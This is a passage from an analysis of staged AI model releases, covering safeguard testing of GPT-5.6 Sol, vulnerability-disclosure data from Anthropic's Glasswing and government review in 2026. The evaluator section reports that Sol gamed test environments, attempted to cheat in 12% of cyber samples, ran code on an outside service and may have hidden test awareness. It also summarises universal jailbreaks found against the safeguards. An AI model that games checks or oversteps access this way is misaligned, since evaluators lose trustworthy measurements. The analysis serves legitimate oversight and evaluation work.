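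UK AISI got a worse result, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. It reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and tried again after OpenAI had improved the safeguards. Some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

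OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, but does not claim that it can eliminate them. The few hours UK AISI needed fall short of that aim. However, UK AISI had access that attackers lack. It could read the safety reasoner's thinking and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw at once what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would have to work this out by trial and error, and might lose an account. The finding shows that 80 chip-years of automated search had left weaknesses that human experts could find quickly, though it doesn't show that criminals could exploit them as quickly.

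### What changed between the two system cards

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Recall of the cybersecurity scan, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Recall on users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Recall on the model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Best jailbreak from the automated search | Cut from 10.0% to 0% | Same result |
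| Private red-teaming | Mentioned, with no separate account | Four groups, with dates and conditions |
| UK AISI's tests of the safeguards | No account | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Effect on legitimate users | No headline finding | OpenAI acknowledges friction and offers a way to retry |

The most useful addition to the final card is the outside testing, which showed that a government institute could keep finding new attacks on the safeguards. The preview card reported that OpenAI's best attack no longer worked, but did not include this finding.

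Recall barely changed, rising for users' prompts and falling slightly for the model's answers and overall. OpenAI does not explain these changes or give the number of examples, so the cause could be a change to the scan, a change to the test or chance. The figures are not evidence that the preview made the scan better at catching misuse.

OpenAI also narrowed a claim about the model. The preview card's discussion of cybersecurity policy said that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the final card, that discussion says they are better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The narrower wording fits a result reported only in the final card. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10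 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. OpenAI kept the broader wording in the final card's opening summary, which more people will read.

The two judgements in the table show that OpenAI decided on the preview and the public release separately, though its framework does not clearly require separate decisions. When it made the second decision, OpenAI could no longer rely on knowing its users, and it knew that UK AISI had repeatedly broken the safeguards. It argued for release on the grounds that it could make attacks slow and detectable, and that defenders would benefit from having the model.

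### What a clean record can prove

A company may learn little about misuse by watching its preview users. This could be true even if, for example, the users sent 50,000 requests and the safeguards failed on none of them.

Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one request. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the preview has no failures in 50,000 requests, the limit is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If the public then sends 100 million requests a day, the safeguards could still fail up to 6,000 times a day.

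To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million requests without a failure. That is three days of full public traffic, and 20 organisations could not produce that many requests in two weeks.

The 6,000 is an upper limit. The true rate may be much lower, and many failures would give an attacker only one useless fragment. But the calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that preview users behave like the public. Vetted partners want help with their own work and have no reason to attack the safeguards. Suppose that after release one request in 1,000 is an attempted jailbreak, and that the safeguards fail on one in five of those attempts. That makes 20,000 failures a day, more than three times the supposed limit. The same safeguards could have had a perfect record in the preview if no partner attacked them, so that record would not show how good they are.

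The requests are not independent either, because employees of the same few companies ask similar things and an automated agent may send hundreds of nearly identical requests in an hour. If the 50,000 requests contain only as much information as 500 independent ones, the limit rises to 3/500, or 600,000 failures a day. The company can also count only the failures it notices, so if its reviewers would catch only half, the limit doubles.

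OpenAI also uses a method called deployment simulation, which comes closer to ordinary public use without releasing the model. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and counts the replies that break its rules. For Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates for forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

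Replaying requests that people sent to an older model gives a much broader sample than a small preview can. However, it cannot show how an attacker would change tactics after encountering the new model's safeguards. It also measures the model's replies without the outer layers of protection.

Only testers who try to break the safeguards can supply evidence about misuse. Their results cannot show how often the safeguards would fail in public use, because red teams choose their attacks deliberately. But one universal jailbreak is enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards are secure, however many partners have used the model without incident. Planners should therefore include red-team testers in the preview or run their tests alongside it, and should not count partners' good behaviour as evidence about misuse.

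### False blocks

Vetted partners reveal false blocks much better than they reveal rare failures against attackers. Almost everything they ask is legitimate, so nearly every block is a mistake or at least hinders legitimate work. False blocks are also common enough to count in a small sample. If the safeguards wrongly stop 50 of 50,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 37 to 66, so the company knows that the rate among these users is close to one in 1,000.

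The rate of false blocks per request can still understate how often tasks are interrupted. An AI agent that sends 200 requests during a task, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false block, has about an 18% chance of hitting at least one, which may end the task. A company testing agents should count interrupted tasks as well as blocked requests, and measure the delays when the system pauses an answer and then lets it continue.

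OpenAI said the preview would examine false blocks and promised to use participants' feedback to reduce them. The final card's discussion of the safeguards does not include the false-block rate for preview users, the number who complained, or the changes their feedback produced. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the preview's results on false blocks, the question its users were best suited to answer.

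OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more "potentially harmful" cybersecurity activity than those of previous models. That figure includes activity that only looked harmful, so the increase could come from catching more attackers, stopping more defenders, or both. The claim is missing from the preview card's opening summary, and OpenAI does not say whether it tightened the safeguards during the preview or started with them that strict.

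OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder some honest users. It let people in ChatGPT and Codex resend a blocked prompt to a less capable model, and said it was starting conservatively and would loosen the restrictions as it learned. The resend option is a reasonable compromise because a weaker model is less useful to an attacker. However, it helps less when a defender needs Sol's full ability, and OpenAI mentioned no equivalent for software that calls the model through the API.

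For biology, OpenAI published figures that show both sides of the trade-off, though they cover only the refusals trained into the model and come from prepared test prompts. Both cards give the same results:

| Kind of biology request | Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Wrongly refused | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Useful for both research and harm | Unsafe answer | 7.4% | 8.9% |
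| Severe risk | Unsafe answer | 4.2% | 5.7% |

Sol refused far fewer harmless requests and gave somewhat more unsafe answers. OpenAI relies on the outer layers to stop those answers, so the trade-off may be worthwhile. But a company could mislead readers by publishing only the first row, which shows the improvement, or only the other two, which show the decline. Any report on a preview should give both kinds of error, measured on the complete system.

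The choice of participants also limits what a developer can learn about false blocks from a preview. Because the GPT-5.6 preview left out ChatGPT, OpenAI learned little about how false blocks affect students, hobbyists or people asking a single question about a suspicious email. It also has to separate out the results from organisations that used relaxed safeguards, since the public would not get those safeguards.

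### Mythos Preview had monitoring without blocks

*Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes classifiers that monitored three kinds of activity during the first stage of Claude Mythos Preview's release. Prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, have almost no innocent purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, have some innocent purposes but could cause serious harm. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, are often innocent. The classifiers blocked no exchanges because only trusted defenders had access, so this stage could not show how blocking would work in public. Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk dual uses in later models for general release.

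A stage without blocks can help a developer adjust them before they are introduced. Anthropic could count how often its monitoring flagged partners' legitimate work, and so estimate how many false blocks a blocking version would have caused. The estimate would be too high for the general public, since the partners had joined Project Glasswing specifically to look for flaws. A developer cannot learn from such a stage whether the blocks resist attack, or whether honest users who are blocked would rephrase the request, switch to another model, give up or do something else.

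Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing, according to Anthropic. Fable 5's customers therefore faced blocks that Glasswing partners had not faced with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's planned trial on a Claude Opus model was better preparation for the public release than the partners' use of Mythos Preview, at least if the Opus users faced the same blocks.

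With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept blocking the same risky dual-use exchanges but allowed some vulnerability discovery. The company may have found that the earlier blocks stopped too much defensive work, or it may have changed its view of the danger. If the blocks were stopping too much defensive work, a small preview of Fable 5 with them on could have exposed the problem sooner.

### What the outside testers could not see

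Several organisations tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, but only some of them tested its safeguards. The results below come from OpenAI's summary of the testers' work in its final card.

| Tester | What it examined | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private red-teaming groups | Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI mitigated all findings | The safeguards changed during testing; no published count of findings |
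| UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round | Testers saw information that attackers would not have |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | 7 of 10 attempts succeeded on one network, none on another | Networks smaller and simpler than real ones |
| Irregular | New flaws in current products | Solved 19 of 197 challenges | Not every device was available for every test |
| METR | Length of software tasks the model can finish alone | No robust measurement | The model cheated unusually often |
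| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models | The model might have recognised tests without mentioning it |

METR measures a model's ability by giving it software tasks and relating its success to the time that people need for the same work. Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. Its score depended heavily on how METR detected these cases and whether it counted them as successes, so METR did not treat the score as a robust measure of ability. It relied instead on other evaluations and incident reports that OpenAI shared, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement rests partly on evidence that OpenAI chose. Neither the score nor the judgement shows whether a malicious customer could get past the cybersecurity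 filters.

UK AISI also saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cybersecurity tests. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service using non-sensitive credentials and set off a security alert at the institute. A preview plan should therefore also cover the testers' own systems.

In separate tests for sabotage of safety research, UK AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models used for comparison, so some differences between the models might have come from what the testers could see. In Apollo's tests, Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

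### Access and time for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's working conditions into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, but most of its points also apply to testing safeguards.

With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning. This is similar to the access customers have, and is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. "Grey-box" access adds limited information from inside the system, such as how the safety filters respond to each request. UK AISI had this kind of access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards. "White-box" access would let an evaluator inspect all of the model's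 internal activity and test the filters separately from the model, so it could find weaknesses that it would miss by only sending requests.

Deeper access also creates a risk, because an attacker could steal a list of working jailbreaks or a description of the filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk with measures other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. They also suggest a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden on the developer's staff.

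Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Finding nothing in a short evaluation is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards work, although finding a universal jailbreak would still prove that they can be bypassed.

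The GPT-5.6 preview included only nine weekdays before the public launch, less than half the Code's period. The private red-teaming groups had 26 weekdays because OpenAI gave them access on 3 June. The final card gives no dates for UK AISI's rounds, so it is unclear how many of them the preview made possible. A company that wants thorough outside testing should start it well before the first customers get access, as OpenAI did with the private groups, or make the preview long enough for that testing.

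One drawback of a longer evaluation is that the model may change during testing and differ from the version the company releases. OpenAI kept repairing GPT-5.6's safeguards in response to findings. The testing was meant to lead to such repairs, but they mean that nobody had spent a month attacking the safeguards released to the public on 9 July. A developer can reduce this problem by freezing the safeguards for the last part of the preview and giving the testers one more round, with a rule agreed beforehand about what happens if they get past them again.

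## Giving defenders time to patch

A limited preview can also protect people who never use the model. If a new model finds software flaws that existing tools miss, its developer can give it to defenders first, so they can fix those flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic relied on this argument when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The argument depends on how long the repairs take and how long attackers go without a comparable model.

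### From a flaw to an installed patch

Removing a flaw takes five steps, and early access to a model speeds up some of them much more than others.

Early access helps most with the first step, when the model finds the flaw. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to the May update on *Project Glasswing*. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

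People then verify the flaw. For open-source software, Anthropic or one of six security firms reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Access to a better model does little to speed this up because the work needs skilled reviewers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling human review "the rate limiting step".

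The next step is to report the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the policy that applied in 2026. Anthropic reports the flaw privately and aims to publish details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic let them share findings with maintainers, regulators and the public if they followed responsible disclosure.

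The maintainer writes and tests a patch. Models can help with this, and according to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by June. In May, the average time to patch a serious flaw found by the model was two weeks. That figure is probably too low, because it could not include flaws that were still unpatched.

Finally, users install the patch. Most have no access to the model, so the preview doesn't help them patch faster. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available and fixing other flaws within days. Operators of critical infrastructure often need longer because their software is hard to update.

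Anthropic says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In the three weeks after it released its scanning product Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had by then patched only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Companies that fix their own code avoid much of the delay because they don't have to report the flaws to anyone else.

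### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that just over 9,300 patches were released. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws.

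The partners' figures come from a survey that 33 of Glasswing's roughly 200 members answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The total would be five or six times higher if the other members had found flaws at the same rate, but those that answered may have been the most active. Nobody outside the programme can check the survey or the partners' repairs, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing each flaw.

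The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
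| Candidates that reviewers checked | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376 |
| Share of those judged valid | 90.6% (1,587) | 94.2% (about 6,000) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

In May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports went to maintainers without a human check, at the maintainers' own request. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical that Anthropic had reported. The share was low partly because many reports were recent.

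The security firms that checked validity worked with Anthropic. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a more independent check, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and counted only 217 fixed flaws. KIberblick traced this figure to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report.

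The choice of figure changes the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, whereas the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The dashboard's count may include flaws that maintainers fixed without using Anthropic's reports, because *About this dashboard* defines a patched flaw as one for which a patch landed after the report was sent. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, found other inconsistencies between Anthropic's lists, so both counts are uncertain.

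The 94.2% is also easy to misread because it covers about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it duplicates another or the maintainer declines to fix it. Claude's severity ratings need even more caution. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same flaws. Any total based on Claude's ratings therefore probably overstates the danger.

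### GPT-6 Cyber's findings in Firefox and Linux

OpenAI reported in November that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all 81 as high severity. It had released fixes for many of them by early November, some based on patches the model proposed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This count is better supported than most in the field because Mozilla, which had to fix the flaws, also assessed them.

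The Linux figures come from OpenAI. The model flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's researchers reproduced 1,726 of these, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, or 1,724, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. The model helped build working exploits for 948, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. With the same research tools, GPT-5.6 Sol helped build 166.

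CNA reported that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was working on fixes for the rest. The announcement gives the number of flaws found, exploited and reported, but not how many Linux flaws were patched.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote three days later that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". His remark suggests that a large project with many paid contributors can keep up, but it does not confirm OpenAI's figures because he was describing work on the kernel as a whole.

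Developers may need to give defenders early access each time they build a much stronger model, even if defenders thoroughly searched the same code with the previous model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview in the spring, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model. GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious flaws months later.

### How much time a lead leaves

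The release of a comparable downloadable model is a natural end point for defenders' head start, because attackers can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that openly downloadable models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on two models.

Suppose the lead is four months, or about 120 days, and a partner reports a flaw on the first day. If the maintainer takes the whole 90-day disclosure period to produce a patch, users have about 30 days to install it before attackers get a downloadable model that could find the same flaw. In general, users have whatever remains of the lead after the flaw has been reported and patched.

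| Lead in days | Day the maintainer gets the report | Days to write the patch | Days left to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 120 | 0 | 14 | 106 |
| 120 | 45 | 14 | 61 |
| 120 | 45 | 90 | −15 |
| 210 | 0 | 90 | 120 |
| 210 | 45 | 90 | 75 |

The 45-day wait is invented for illustration, but real waits can be much longer. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Between then and 2 November, reviewers checked about 4,600 more candidates, or 28 a day. At that rate, they would need about three years to check the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new. Some of these candidates will go straight to maintainers who accept unvetted reports, and those maintainers will have to check them instead.

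A longer head start would help defenders less than it appears to if most flaws wait for review during most of that time. A company could gain more by hiring reviewers before the preview starts, or by scanning fewer projects and following each flaw through to a patch.

Anthropic has since shortened its disclosure deadlines. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). In the first row of the table, a 30-day patch would leave users 90 days to install it instead of 30. But if the maintainer misses the deadline, attackers can learn about an unpatched flaw on day 30, long before they would have had a model able to find it.

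This is a real possibility because maintainers were already missing the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic was still withholding some overdue reports on serious flaws and gave their maintainers 30 more days. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require changes to an internet standard.

Anthropic shortened the deadline because, it says, different models increasingly find the same flaws. Keeping a report private for three months protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in that time. The shorter deadline is sensible if rediscovery is common, but it also implies that Anthropic expects its head starts to be short.

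### Rival models arrived sooner

The calculation above assumes that attackers have to wait for a downloadable model, but other companies' hosted models can shorten defenders' lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later.

Both models later completed a UK AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute also used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to the May update.

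GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Completing the range mainly shows that a model can move through a weakly defended company network. It does not show that GPT-5.5 could have found the same zero-days as Mythos Preview, which were the reason for giving software makers extra time.

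GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so an attacker would have needed a jailbreak or fraudulent access to a more permissive version. The length of Anthropic's lead therefore depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards. If they worked, attackers had to wait for a downloadable model. If they failed at once, the lead was about two weeks. Maintainers took roughly that long on average to patch a serious flaw, so most users would not have had time to install the patch.

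OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, three days after the 90-day period would have ended for a flaw reported on 7 April. The model again had safeguards, though UK AISI's testers, who had inside information, had repeatedly broken them.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. GPT-5.5's earlier success on the range doesn't contradict this, because the prediction was about many companies and Anthropic did not define the class by that test. A company planning a head start for defenders should estimate separately when a rival will match the model's abilities and when attackers will be able to use such abilities freely.

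### The case for a short lead

Supporters of staged release argue that even a brief lead is useful. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off because the risks were credible. He quoted Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD flaw and several Linux flaws and distributed the patches before the public heard about the flaws. An attacker who got a similar model the next day could not use those flaws against anyone who had updated.

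Defenders benefit from a head start even if they cannot fix everything. Partners can start with the software whose failure would do the most harm, and the flaws they fix stay fixed after the head start ends. Mozilla was able to fix 271 flaws in Firefox during the first weeks because it controls the code and can send updates to its users. A few weeks' head start helps such an organisation much more than it helps a volunteer whose library is used in thousands of other products.

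In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He called Glasswing a public relations success and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. If he is right, attackers already had adequate tools in April, and the restriction gave defenders little extra time.

Anthropic did publish a comparison of how well its models exploit flaws, using flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already patched in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and it measured exploitation, whereas Schneier's claim was about finding flaws. Mozilla's tenfold increase is more relevant to his claim, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

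### Too many reports for volunteers

Open-source maintainers used to complain mainly about worthless AI-written reports, but by April 2026 the number of good ones had become the larger problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that open-source projects were now getting real reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. Better filtering cannot solve this problem, because somebody still has to fix the flaws that the good reports identify.

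Bad reports have not disappeared either. In May, Stenberg's team examined five curl flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and found that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. VulnCheck reported that the curl project later reviewed 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. KIberblick traced these figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that it could not view. Curl has been examined unusually closely, so other projects may get more useful results.

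On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly instead, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do, which removes the private period that defenders' head start depends on.

Several programmes try to reduce the burden on maintainers. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits review findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. The Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June. It gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and one standard disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic agrees with maintainers on a workable rate before sending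 a large batch of reports.

A small effort by KIberblick suggests that maintainers fix more of the findings they receive when these have been carefully checked. Its staff verified each of 120 AI-assisted findings in 15 open-source projects before reporting it, and the maintainers have fixed 80%. KIberblick has a scanner to promote and may have chosen easier projects. Still, the fix rate is so far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports that developers should find out how much of the difference comes from the checking.

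### Patches can guide attackers

When an open-source project publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Attackers can then target people who have not updated. Skilled people have always been able to do this, but a capable model could make it much faster.

Astra's success on ExploitBench, where the model receives both the faulty code and the patch, suggests that models can already turn a patched flaw into a working attack on the old version. Anthropic's Firefox comparison also shows that this is possible.

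Anthropic has been waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and will wait 30 days under the new policy. The delay protects users less if a model can work out the details from the patch. Leaving the flaw unpatched would still be worse, since someone else may find it. Once a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, so maintainers of widely used software should prepare automatic updates before a preview produces hundreds of patches.

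So far there is little sign that attackers have used Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck took this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. The low number could also mean that the head start worked and users updated in time, or that attackers exploited other flaws without anyone noticing. ITPro reported that, according to Google's threat researchers, monthly disclosures across all software had more than doubled since the start of 2026 and the number of exploited flaws had risen similarly.

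### Data that would decide the dispute

The most direct test of the head start would use a downloadable model released after it. Researchers could run the model on the old, unpatched versions of the software that Glasswing partners had scanned and see how many of the flaws the partners found it also finds. If it finds flaws that most users had already patched, that would count in favour of the head start. If it finds many that remain unpatched, defenders had a lead but did not use it in time. If it finds hardly any, the deadline was further away than the developer thought. Running models that were public before April on the same code would test Schneier's claim that attackers did not need Mythos.

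This test needs the dates when each flaw was discovered, verified, reported and patched. Anthropic's ledger contains part of this record. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the details, so that outsiders can later check that the details have not changed. But Garrity found in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and that the ledger's publication dates did not match the days the findings actually appeared.

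Installation data matters just as much as the number of patches, which doesn't show how many people had the fix by the time attackers could exploit the flaw. Software makers that collect update statistics could publish the share of users running the corrected version 7, 30 and 90 days after each patch for a serious flaw.

The number of duplicates would help to measure how quickly others find the same flaws, but Anthropic would need to date each finding and separate independent discoveries by outsiders from repeated findings by its own models. Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and Garrity had earlier found 18 flaws that someone patched before Anthropic reported them. If outsiders usually find a flaw within weeks, a long private period does little good. If they take a year, Anthropic's new 30-day deadline may expose users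 to attacks that a longer one would prevent.

The two exploited flaws among 442 mean little unless we know how many to expect without a head start for defenders. Researchers could estimate this by matching Glasswing flaws with others of similar severity in similar software that nobody found through early access, then comparing how often attackers exploited each group.

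## Government review before and during release

Developers that give defenders early access to a model normally choose those defenders themselves. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. President Trump signed an order on 2 June inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before other outsiders see them. By the end of the month, his administration had barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved.

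### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold on a classified test. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop the test. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. The test measures only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology.

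A participating developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, described this as 30 days before public release. In a staged release, the 30 days are counted back from the limited preview, so a company that planned to open a preview on 1 October would give the government access from 1 September at the earliest. The order does not specify how long the preview should last or what happens if officials object to what they find.

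The 30-day period was a compromise. The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

Developers would also work with the government to choose the partners who get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't set criteria for choosing partners or a procedure for resolving disagreements about them. In a separate provision, Trump told the cyber defence agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Organisations of that size had mostly not been included in the companies' own early programmes.

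Trump's order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicated work, confirm the flaws found, and help prioritise patches. This could relieve maintainers who receive reports from several AI companies at once. But the clearinghouse could accumulate a list of serious unpatched flaws. The Treasury has to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, and the NSA could use such a list to break into foreign systems as well as to defend American ones. The order sets no deadline for telling maintainers about a flaw.

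Tech Policy Press reported that, before the order, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale. The signed text rules this out, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

That clause limits only what officials can do under one section of the order, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

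### The restrictions of June and July

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone | |
| 24 June | | Chief executive Sam Altman tells staff that the release will be limited |
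| 26 June | The department frees Mythos 5 for listed organisations | The preview opens with about 20 partners |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces a public launch |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 becomes generally available |

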